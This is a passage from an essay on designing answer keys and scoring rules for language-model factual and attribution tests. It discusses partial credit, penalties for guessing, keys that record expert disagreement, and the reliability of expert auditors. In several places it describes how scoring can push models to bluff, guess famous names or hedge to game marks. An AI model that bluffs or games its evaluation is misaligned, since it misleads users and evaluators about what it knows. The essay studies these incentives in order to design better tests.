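Here $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. A partially correct answer adds nothing to the numerator, so it avoids the penalty for an error but scores the same as an abstention.

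The other two accuracy measures don't distinguish partial answers from abstentions either. Accuracy is $c$ divided by the total, and the hallucination rate is $i/(p+i+a)$, so replacing partial answers with abstentions changes neither. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 20 partly right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its index is 20, its accuracy is 40% and its hallucination rate is 33%. If it had also abstained on the 20 questions it got partly right, all three figures would be the same. The raw counts are needed to see how often a model is partly right.

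It is also unclear what counts as partial. Much like GRANOLA, the partial grade covers accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as vague ones. An answer that contradicts the key is incorrect, so an answer with the right author but the wrong venue is incorrect if the key lists the venue.

If the question asks only who introduced activation addition, and the key lists only Turner and colleagues, answer A could receive any of three grades. Under the instructions, an answer with more detail than the key appears to count as partial, so A would score zero. But in one of their worked examples, an answer that adds the full form of an acronym counts as correct, and by that precedent A would earn a point. If the judge can tell that the venue is false, it might mark A incorrect and deduct a point.

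The grading of vague answers is also uneven. For a question about coal, "25" is partially correct when the key is 24.8. For a question about a NumPy version, "1.5" is incorrect when the key is 1.5.0, because version numbers must match exactly. Another question asks who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, and the key is Carl Ginet. A response that admits to not knowing but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet is graded as not attempted, so it earns no credit for narrowing the field to two names. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* recommends partial credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately, which would probably favour this response over a plain "I don't know".

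### Does partial credit reward guessing famous names?

A sceptic might say that partial credit rewards models for guessing famous names. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote *Corrigibility* with three others, so a model that answers "Yudkowsky" to every question about early alignment research will sometimes earn partial credit without knowing anything about the idea in question.

Whether guessing pays depends on the penalty for being wrong. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the chances that a guess is correct, partly correct and wrong. If partial credit is $s$, the penalty is $k$ and an abstention scores zero, the expected score from guessing is

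$$p + qs - rk$$

Take a model with $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$:

| Partial credit | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.5$ | +0.35 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| $s = 0$ | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

For this model, guessing breaks even at a penalty of 0.4 without partial credit and 0.7 with half marks for partly correct answers. The objection is therefore right for penalties between those values, where guessing is worthwhile only because of partial credit. At a penalty of 0.5, for example, the model gains by guessing with partial credit and loses without it. At a penalty of 1, it loses either way.

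The remedy is to raise the penalty along with the partial credit, but penalties have their own drawback. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 would still discourage the guess in the table if partial answers earned nothing, but not if they earned half marks.

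An examiner can also measure how much credit guessing gets by scoring a dummy model that gives the same famous name every time. If the dummy scores 0.15 per question, a real model that scores 0.20 hasn't shown much knowledge. It also helps to include questions where the obvious name is wrong, such as who suggested the word "corrigibility".

### Telling the model how it will be marked

The incentive to guess is stronger when marking is all-or-nothing and wrong answers carry no penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests are training them to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of marking, with no credit for "I don't know".

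The tenth, WildBench, does give partial credit through a 1-to-10 rubric. But Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" may score lower on it than a "fair" answer containing invented details. Partial credit can therefore encourage bluffing too, if the rubric ranks a partly false answer above an honest abstention.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with confidence $c$ then expects

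$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For 75%, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

A follow-up article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on the SimpleQA questions with four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the marking rule. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the rule was stated, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models may do better.

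Some examiners prefer not to state the rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4 without telling the systems, to measure their default behavior. Users rarely specify a penalty either, so this is closer to ordinary use. But a low score might mean either that the model is overconfident or that it assumed wrong guesses weren't penalized.

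These proposals sort answers into correct, wrong and abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious an error is. A test of attribution could extend the stated rule to partial credit. For example, the instructions could offer 1 point for a complete attribution, 0.6 for the right person alone and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct 0.2 for a false venue or year and 1 for the wrong person. A model that could name Turner but not the venue would then have a reason to leave the venue out.

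## The case for answer keys that record disagreement

Partial credit doesn't help much with answer C, because informed people disagree about whether Russell coined "AI alignment". An examiner who wants to keep such a question needs a key that records more than one position.

The best argument for this approach is that a one-name key can fail the better response, which credits both Turner's group and Li's, and pass one that names only Turner's. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models for popular tests, so a key that lists only "Bell" will probably also encourage models to tell people that the telephone had a sole, undisputed inventor. Dropping the question avoids this, but then the test can't measure whether a model knows about the dispute.

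### Accepting a set of answers

The simplest design is a list of every answer the examiner will accept. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to open-ended factual questions, where earlier tests had assumed that each question had one clear answer. It drew its questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. When several annotators had answered the same NQ-Open question, two annotators' answers matched only 49.2% of the time on average.

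For the development and test questions, Min and colleagues built each key in three steps:

1. Two workers separately searched Wikipedia and listed every plausible answer.
2. For each answer, they edited the question slightly so that only that answer fitted.
3. A third worker checked both lists and combined the valid entries, unless the lists already matched exactly.

More than half of these questions had several answers. New York, for example, was founded in 1624 if the question refers to the Dutch settlement, and in 1664 if it refers to the renamed English city.

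The first two workers' lists matched with an F-score of only 60.8%. After the third worker's check, a sample of 50 agreed with the researchers' own judgement at 89.0%. People seem to miss valid answers easily but mostly recognise them when someone else finds them, so an examiner who writes a key alone will probably leave out some originators.

If a response gives $m$ answers, the key holds $n$, and $c$ of them match, precision is $c/m$ and recall is $c/n$. The F-score simplifies to

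$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use a different rule for questions that ask for one example. Every answer in the response must be in the accepted set, but the response doesn't have to give them all. Suppose the key for steering vectors computed from contrasting activations lists Turner's group and Li's:

| Response | Goloburda and colleagues | F-score |
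|---|---|---|
| Turner's group | correct | 0.67 |
| Turner's group and Li's group | correct | 1 |
| Both groups and a false third | incorrect | 0.80 |

The F-score ranks the response with a false name above the one that is true but incomplete. If a model can correctly name one originator, adding a guess raises its expected score when the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Under the stricter rule, adding a guess never helps. The F-score suits "Who developed this?", where the examiner wants every name, and the stricter rule suits "Name someone who developed this".

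*AmbigQA* is only a partial precedent. Most of its questions have several answers because the wording is loose, and each reading has a definite answer. That resembles a multi-origin idea or a question that doesn't specify a credit role more than it resembles the history of "AI alignment", where the evidence can conflict even when the wording is clear.

### Sorting the answers by credit role

The edited questions in *AmbigQA* come close to a second design, in which the key states what each person did. "Who sings the song?" becomes one question about the group and another about the lead singer. In the full version of the task, a model has to supply the edited questions too, and the score for each answer is

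$$c_i = \max_j \; \mathbb{1}[y_i \in Y_j]\, f(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's answer and $Y_j$ is the set of accepted wordings for entry $j$ in the key. The function $f$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's edited question $x_i$ resembles the key's question $x_j$. A correct name therefore gets little or no credit if it is attached to the wrong question.

A key for corrigibility could work in the same way:

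| Credit role | Accepted answer |
|---|---|
| Suggested the word | Robert Miles |
| Discussed the concept before it had that name | researchers at MIRI |
| Set it out in the first paper | the four authors of *Corrigibility* |

The answer "Miles suggested the word" earns the mark for naming. The answer "Miles came up with the concept" gives the right name but the wrong role, and the marker should record that error separately, because it is a different mistake from naming someone who had no part in it. A marker using only a flat list of accepted names would pass both answers.

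The examiner has to fit the key to each question, not just to each idea. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine tests of whether models follow written policies and finds a key that doesn't fit its question. The example comes from ConditionalQA, which attaches conditions to its answers much as this design attaches roles. The question asks who, other than a colleague or a trade union representative, can accompany a worker to a meeting if the employer's policy allows it, but the stored answers still include the colleague and the representative. Similarly, an examiner who reuses the corrigibility key for "Who besides Miles helped to introduce corrigibility?" has to remove Miles first.

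### Giving marks in proportion to expert support

Medical examiners have long used a third design, the script concordance test, for problems on which competent doctors disagree. A candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, receives a new piece of information, and rates its effect from −2 to +2. A panel of experts answers the same items, and the panel's answers become the key. In the scoring rule that Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues (2005) describe in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, the mark for answer $a$ is

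$$s(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of experts who chose it and $n_{\max}$ is the number who chose the most popular answer. If ten experts split six, three and one, the three answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17.

To apply this to attributions, suppose that ten alignment researchers each choose one answer to two questions. **This panel and its votes are invented.**

| Question | Answer | Votes | Mark |
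|---|---|---|---|
| Who invented activation steering? | Turner's group | 4 | 1 |
| | Subramani's group | 3 | 0.75 |
| | Dathathri's group | 2 | 0.50 |
| | Li's group | 1 | 0.25 |
| Who coined "AI alignment"? | MIRI | 5 | 1 |
| | Stuart Russell | 3 | 0.60 |
| | The evidence doesn't settle it | 2 | 0.40 |

An answer that credits Turner's group earns full marks, although six of the ten experts chose someone else. Dividing its votes by the size of the panel would give 0.4, which better reflects the lack of agreement, but then no answer could earn full marks. The rule also gives only 0.4 to "the evidence doesn't settle it", which is arguably the most accurate answer to the second question. The votes would differ if each expert could pick every reasonable answer instead of just one.

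Researchers have already scored language models against panels of experts. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* tested four models on 750 script concordance questions. The best, GPT-4o, scored 63.6%, below senior residents and attending physicians. These models are long out of date. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026), models agreed with a breast cancer panel on 54% to 64% of first choices. Counting the top two choices and leaving out yes-or-no questions raised agreement to between 77% and 89%. The amount of disagreement a key allows can therefore affect a score more than the choice of model does.

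### Scoring the whole distribution

A model can also predict how the experts will split, and scoring that prediction uses more of the panel's information than marking a single answer. Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of research competitions, developed ways to score such predictions. The 2021 edition covered language and image tasks, and the 2023 edition focused on subjective judgements such as whether a text is offensive. Both used cross-entropy, which gives an infinite penalty to a prediction that assigns zero probability to an answer chosen by even one annotator.

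The organisers dropped cross-entropy for the third edition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. For categories with no natural order, they used the Manhattan distance

$$D = \sum_k |p_k - t_k|$$

where $p_k$ is the share the model predicts for answer $k$ and $t_k$ is the share of annotators who chose it. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. For the invented votes on "AI alignment", putting everything on Russell scores |0 − 0.5| + |1 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2|, or 1.4. Putting everything on MIRI scores 1.0, and an even three-way split scores 0.33.

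For ordered scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share of probability that must move by the distance it moves and adds up the results. This would suit dates. If half of a panel says 2014 and half says 2015, an answer of 2013 is off by 1.5 years on average, and an answer of 1960 is off by 54.5 years. The Manhattan distance is 2 for both answers.

Fifteen teams took part. The table compares the best result on each dataset with two simple baselines, one that always predicts the most common distribution in the training data and one that predicts at random. Lower is better:

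| Task | Distance | Best system | Most common | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Whether one text implies another | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Sarcasm | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Paraphrase | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |

The irony result is less impressive than it looks. With two possible labels, a distance of 0.422 means the best system's estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline.

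Teams could also predict each annotator's label. The score for irony was the error rate, the average of $|t-p|$ over annotators, where $t$ is the actual label (0 or 1) and $p$ the predicted one. The best system had an error rate of 0.289, against 0.316 for always predicting the most common label, and no other team significantly beat that baseline. The three leading teams overall built their distributions from these individual predictions.

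Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so LeWiDi didn't measure whether a system could predict the views of new people. An alignment test would usually need to measure this, because nobody has a large record of how particular researchers assign credit. Predicting the split correctly demonstrates knowledge of what the field believes, which is useful but isn't the same as knowledge of who did what.

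### Requiring a report of the dispute

In the fourth design, a response to a contested question earns full marks only if it reports the dispute. The rubric could require a statement that the credit is unsettled, the main positions, and a piece of evidence for each. A full answer about who coined "AI alignment" might say that Rob Bensinger recalls Russell suggesting the term to MIRI in 2014, that Russell reportedly denied coining it, and that MIRI's own drafts adopted "aligned AI" that November. An answer could still say which account seems more likely.

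The closest tested rule comes from Goloburda and colleagues, who wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks information that the reader needs, such as "When was that building constructed?" GPT-5 judged the responses under a separate rule for each type, and a human annotator checked a sample:

| Question type | A response is right if | Agreement |
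|---|---|---|
| Single answer | it gives the right answer and no conflicting one | 98.0% |
| Several valid answers | every answer it gives is in the accepted set | 99.3% |
| Ambiguous | it asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines, and commits to no answer | 100% |

These figures are encouraging, but the samples were small. One annotator labelled 50 responses per model for each type. The check probably covered three models, or 150 responses per type, because 149 out of 150 rounds to 99.3%, while no whole number out of the 250 responses from five models does. That would mean three disagreements on the first type, one on the second and none on the third. Even with no disagreements in 150 responses, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

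The 100% agreement is also the least informative of the three. The prompt told models to provide only the answer, and the models asked for clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. A judge that labelled every response "answered" would have agreed with the annotator nearly every time. Goloburda and colleagues say Cohen's kappa confirms the close agreement, but the sample can have contained very few good responses for the judge to identify.

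Their rule for ambiguous questions also doesn't work well for disputed credit. A bare refusal passes, but a response that sets out both accounts of where the name "AI alignment" came from and concludes that MIRI probably chose it could fail because it commits to an answer. The rule makes sense when only the user can supply the missing fact, but a user who asks about the origin of "AI alignment" can't settle the dispute by clarifying the question.

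The study gives another reason to record valid alternatives. If a model knows $N$ equally good answers, it may give each a probability of about $1/N$, which lowers its score on common measures of confidence. All 16 measures tested became worse at separating right responses from wrong ones when questions had several valid answers. For example, the score for asking the model how confident it was fell from 0.61 to 0.26, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than random. A model that names Turner's group half the time and Li's the other half might look ignorant for the same reason.

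No finite answer key can cover a question with an unlimited number of good answers, such as "Who has contributed to interpretability?" *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) therefore leaves out questions of this kind when it scores the quality of responses.

### Marks for answers B and C

Answer B says that Kenneth Li and co-authors invented activation steering, and answer C says that Stuart Russell coined "AI alignment" in 2014. With the invented panel, and counting only the credit, they would receive these marks:

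| Design | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted set, any name with at least one vote | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted set, any name with at least two votes | 0 | 1 |
| Accepted set, F-score over all names with a vote | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Key sorted by credit role | 0 (right name, wrong role) | depends on the entry for naming |
| Share of experts | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Report of the dispute required | 0 | 0 |

The worst mark in the table is the 1 for B, which is false on a broad reading of the term but gets full marks because of one expert's vote. The key sorted by role handles B best because it identifies the mistake, crediting Li's group with one method and not the whole field.

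Roles help less with C. They separate "value alignment" from "AI alignment", but who coined the second term is disputed. If the entry lists only MIRI, C gets zero because of a plausible inference, and if it lists Russell too, C gets full marks for stating as fact something he reportedly denied. The examiner would do better to flag that one entry as disputed and apply the fourth design to it. A zero for C is harsh if the model was asked only for a name, so the examiner should instruct it to mention any serious dispute.

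### Keeping questions that nobody can settle

An examiner can also keep a disputed question without scoring it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The team verified 668 questions as written, repaired 1,143, and released the other 689 as a separate "uncertain" set.

A question belonged in this set if settling it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, specialist knowledge the reviewers lacked, or the resolution of a disagreement between experts. Each question has one label for the source of the uncertainty and another for the kind of expert who might resolve it. For answer C, the labels might be "conflicting recollections" and "someone with MIRI's 2014 correspondence". If a dated email turned up, the examiner could move the question into the scored set.

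The uncertain set doesn't measure how much experts disagree. Only about a quarter of the humanities and social science questions that failed the first check had clearly valid wording, and the wording of most of the rest was rated uncertain, not wrong. But Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computer science, and sent questions that depended on subjective conventions straight to the uncertain set. Some of those questions may have good answers that a historian could find.

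The label also protects a model from losing marks because of flaws in the test. The models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been repaired. Disputed questions can't be repaired this way, so leaving them out of the score is the cautious choice, although a model then gets no credit for understanding the dispute.

### Hedging, fringe claims and popularity

Answer keys that record disagreement could reward a model for never committing itself, a risk already seen in script concordance tests. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed one such test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* and found that a candidate who chose the midpoint every time would have beaten most of those who used the scale properly. They recommend against basing credit on the share of experts who chose each answer. Attribution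 questions ask for names, which have no midpoint, so the result applies only by analogy, but a model could answer "experts disagree" to much the same effect. The distance measure has this weakness too, since an even split scored better than either firm answer on "AI alignment".

Mixing disputed questions with settled ones removes most of the benefit of calling everything disputed. If 80 of 100 questions have clear answers, a model that does this can score at most 20. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* (2020) describes a similar practice in medical exams, balancing items with middle answers against items with extreme ones. The examiners also removed items on which the experts varied too much, but doing that here would discard the disagreements the key is meant to record. Requiring named positions and evidence is better, because a model can't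 produce Bensinger's recollection or the dates of MIRI's drafts by hedging.

Another objection is that open keys admit fringe claims. An entry threshold helps, but a small panel applies it crudely. If the examiner draws ten experts at random and requires two votes, the chance that a position gets in is

$$1 - (1-q)^{10} - 10q(1-q)^9$$

where $q$ is the share of the whole field that holds it. That is about 2% for a view held by one expert in fifty, and 85% for one held by three in ten. For a view held by one in ten, it is only 26%, so the threshold keeps out nearly all cranks but also most small minorities. The examiner should therefore let in any claim with good dated evidence, however few votes it gets. Miles's claim to the word "corrigibility", for example, rested on a Facebook comment.

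The most serious objection is that expert votes measure popularity. *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026) acknowledges that its script concordance scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. Suppose nine of ten experts learned from the popular guide that credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, and only one knew of the 2020 work by Vig's and Geiger's groups. The mistaken credit to Meng and colleagues would earn full marks, while the better answer would earn 0.11.

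Supporters can reply that votes should never overrule documents. If a dated paper settles who published first, the key should give that answer, whatever the panel believes. Votes are more useful when documents don't settle the question, or when experts disagree about what counts as the same idea, as with superposition. Even then, some of the disagreement may be due to expert error, which the key would record along with the votes.

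## How reliable expert raters are as the standard

Whether an answer key should record disagreement depends on why the experts disagree. If some of them are wrong, more careful work should remove the disagreement, and a single key makes sense, with or without partial credit. If the question has several good answers, removing the disagreement would throw away information.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors, such as slips and misread instructions, from cases where raters give different but equally valid labels. Valid differences can be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot responses. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Error probably explains a larger share of disagreements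 about credit. Two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong, but whether Turner's group posted its results in May 2023 is a question of fact.

An examiner with labels from several raters could also use the diagnostic in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which estimates whether the labels for a task fit one shared truth or consistent differences between raters. A mistake that many raters make would also look like a shared truth, though.

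### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy directly. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. AI systems wrote long research reports on questions the students had posed, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew, and students had to pass them to receive full pay.

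Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Some of the planted errors were misattributions. One credited each of two papers on antibiotic resistance with the other's finding.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so the 60.8% doesn't mean that specialists would be wrong about 39% of ordinary claims. A specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 of the hidden claims were true, at least 33 of those mistakes were false claims that they accepted. The study shows that specialists often miss plausible errors. Popular misattributions are plausible errors, so anyone writing an answer key may miss them too.

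Expertise was also narrower than job titles suggest. In a pilot, people who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate at checking a report on models that look up documents. An interpretability researcher may similarly be a poor judge of where the idea of corrigibility came from.

### Citation errors that experts overlook

Experts can miss errors even in answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, sorted the faults in 68 answers to scientists' questions into 20 patterns. They then asked ten other scientists to write questions about papers they had written themselves. The scientists first noted anything that seemed wrong with a language model's answers, and then went through a checklist based on the patterns. Four of the patterns matter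 most for attribution:

| Pattern | What it covers | Experts who reported it unprompted | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic accuracy issues | right concept, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Reference confusion | mixing up sources and their content, such as matching a paper's findings to the wrong year | 4 | 0 |
| Source confusion | crediting one paper with another's methods or findings | 3 | 2 |
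| Hallucinated citation information | inventing all or part of a citation, such as an author, venue or date | 1 | 8 |

Only one expert reported invented citation details unprompted, after noticing errors in their own name, but eight reported them when using the checklist. These scientists knew the papers as well as anyone could, but most didn't think to check the citations. Some of the increase may come from reading the answers a second time. The checklist had 34 questions and tired the experts, so a rubric for attributions should probably ask only about the person, the credit role, the work, the venue and the year.

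Answer A credits the right people but places activation addition at NeurIPS 2022, so it fits the pattern of right concept and wrong details. Answer B is harder to classify because Li's group and its method are real and the answer only overstates their role. The closest pattern is probably "misinterpretation", which covers misunderstandings of a paper's content.

Answer C does not fit naturally into the schema. Martin-Boyle and colleagues could treat each scientist as the authority on the content of their own papers, but nobody has that authority over who coined "AI alignment". The schema is therefore useful for partly correct attributions but much less useful for contested ones.

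### How far alignment researchers agree

TASTE is the closest evidence on alignment researchers themselves, although it concerns the quality of research proposals rather than credit. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each of 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, first alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they hadn't spoken to, so that partners who merely gave way to each other wouldn't raise the agreement rate.

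Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. After discussion they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion didn't help overall. Agreement rose only when the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so this rise could be due to chance.

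To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. With chance at 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.54. The estimate is fairly soft:

- Many pairs had no outside researcher who had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Using only the 50 pairs that one outside researcher could judge gives 83%.
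- Removing surplus pairs at random, instead of by their fixed rule, gives anything from 70% to 82%.
- One researcher supplied the reference preference for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the key leans heavily on that person's taste.

The 77% figure describes pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, so the 53% figure is a better guide to how often these researchers agree when hard cases are included. SimpleQA similarly removes hard cases by requiring two trainers to agree.

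Credit should be easier to judge than a proposal in one respect, because a dated post or paper often settles part of a question about credit, whereas no document can settle whether future work will succeed and matter. But judging credit also requires knowledge of a particular history, and raters may be judging colleagues, rivals or themselves. Raters in TASTE did not have this conflict of interest, because a model wrote the proposals. Agreement about credit could therefore be above or below 77%.

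### Five causes of disagreement

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. The most common causes were different expectations about what would work (23%) and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%). In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 11% came from confusing text or doubt about how far a proposal answered its prompt, and 9% from one researcher not knowing about earlier work. The rest had other causes. So over two fifths of the disagreements were differences of judgement, and at least a quarter came from misreading or unclear wording.

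For credit, the causes are somewhat different, and so are the remedies:

| Cause | Example | Discussion | Documents | More raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | misreading a date | usually removes it | remove it if the rater rereads them | outvote it, if they work independently |
| Missing evidence | not knowing about the 2020 work on activation patching | helps if someone present has the evidence | remove it where they exist | may outvote the one person who knows |
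| Different credit roles | one rater names Miles for the word, another names MIRI for the concept | removes it | show who did what | don't help |
| Different standards of credit | first statement against first demonstration | makes the difference clear | don't help | only measure the split |
| Personal stake | favouring one's own group | may expose it | limit what people can claim | help if they have no stake |

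The examiner should try to remove the first two, because they are errors. When experts disagree because they have different credit roles in mind, the examiner should usually make the question more precise rather than record a dispute in the answer key. When they apply different standards, the key should record the disagreement, because it is informative and more reading won't resolve it.

Adding raters helps less than one might expect. In TASTE, averaging a confident researcher's score with their partner's earlier score gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% without averaging. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, second raters from slightly different specialities often deferred to the first rater, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

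Personal stake is the hardest problem to handle, because the people with the most to gain often know the most. *Percentage-based Author Contribution Index* argues that a paper's authors are best placed to judge each person's contribution. *Authorship Matrix* argues that everyone on a paper with many authors feels free to claim any amount of credit. Both claims are plausible, so an examiner should collect testimony from the people involved but give more weight to statements that credit a rival, as when Turner's group credited Li's.

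Documents don't fully solve this problem either, because an author list is weak evidence of who had the idea. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools two surveys of 823 first authors in total, 16% of whom admitted to adding an honorary author, someone who hadn't earned a place on the paper. The rate in alignment may be quite different.

### Auditing a disputed answer

Huang and colleagues propose a way to correct errors in a key while using it, which they call audit-then-score:

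1. Experts write a first version of the key, with a verdict and a reason for each claim.
2. A model, called the challenger, judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert or another model, compares the challenge with the reason in the key and accepts it if the evidence is stronger.
4. The accepted challenges go into a new, numbered version of the key.
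5. The examiner scores the challenger against the new version.

Huang and colleagues had the same specialists audit three successively stronger challengers. Over the paper's four rounds, one unaided and three audits, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change of task. An expert working unaided has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. The specialists also saw the same claims repeatedly, which may explain some of the gain.

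The audits took less of the experts' time than the first round, which took 65.5% of it. Auditing only a random half of the disputes would still have brought final accuracy to 85.3%.

Suppose the answer key for an alignment test lists Stuart Russell as the person who coined "AI alignment", based on Rob Bensinger's recollection. A challenger answers "MIRI", citing Russell's reported denial and Bensinger's account of why MIRI chose the name. The auditor would probably find this case stronger. But if the auditor can only accept or reject the challenge, accepting it replaces one overconfident answer with another, and the next challenger could reverse the change.

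The auditor needs a third option, such as DeepFact's label "inconclusive", which is for evidence that is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution. The new entry could use that label and list both candidates with the evidence for each. But Huang and colleagues merge "inconclusive" with "contradictory" when they score models. An attribution test should keep the two labels separate, or answer C would get the same label as an answer crediting someone who had nothing to do with the term.

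Auditing works better when dated documents exist. Even if most of a panel shared the popular mistake about activation patching, a single challenger could correct it by submitting the two papers from 2020.

### Do challenges from models pull the key towards the model?

Experts can also abandon a correct answer when a model challenges it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the model got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this problem, but gave no measurable help when the model was right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards a model's suggestions, but did not establish whether experts would be less influenced.

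The specialists in DeepFact resisted fairly well, but not completely. Huang and colleagues report how experts' verdicts changed, as percentages of the hidden claims. Converted to counts, the figures, which match the first audit, are:

| Challenger's verdict | Claims | Experts right before the audit | Experts right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 104 | 64 (62%) | 96 (92%) |
| Wrong | 39 | 23 (59%) | 19 (49%) |

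The challenger persuaded experts to abandon four correct answers, but it also led them to correct 32 mistakes. Corrections outnumbered new errors because the challenger was right about 73% of the claims. The balance could be much worse for obscure alignment history, where a model may have learned only the popular version. The hidden claims also had clear answers, and experts may be easier to sway when the evidence conflicts.

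Mistakes that the expert and the model share are harder to fix. The expert was also wrong on 16 of the 39 claims that the challenger got wrong, and none of these improved. The procedure is unlikely to correct shared mistakes, because a model that agrees with the key doesn't challenge it. If the experts and the model all learned the same popular mistake, repeated audits won't remove it from the key.

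This also distorts the challenger's score. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 70 of 100 attributions and challenges the other 30, and the auditor accepts 12 of the challenges. The model's score rises from 70 to 82. It can't fall, because nobody rechecks the 70. If the model and the key are both wrong on six of those 70, the correct score is 76.

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect reference. In discrepancy analysis, they retest only the patients on whom the two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. DeepFact's results may have a similar bias, because two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, challenged the key before the researchers scored them on the revised key. One of them beat GPT-Researcher,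 which had never challenged the key, by 83.4% to 69.1%, and some of that lead may come from the revisions.

To guard against drift, Huang and colleagues keep testing the key on the hidden claims, tie every score to a numbered version, and plan a new expert audit whenever revisions exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also tried accepting a revision only when a second, automated auditor agreed, but this slightly lowered the final accuracy, from 90.9% to 90.2%.

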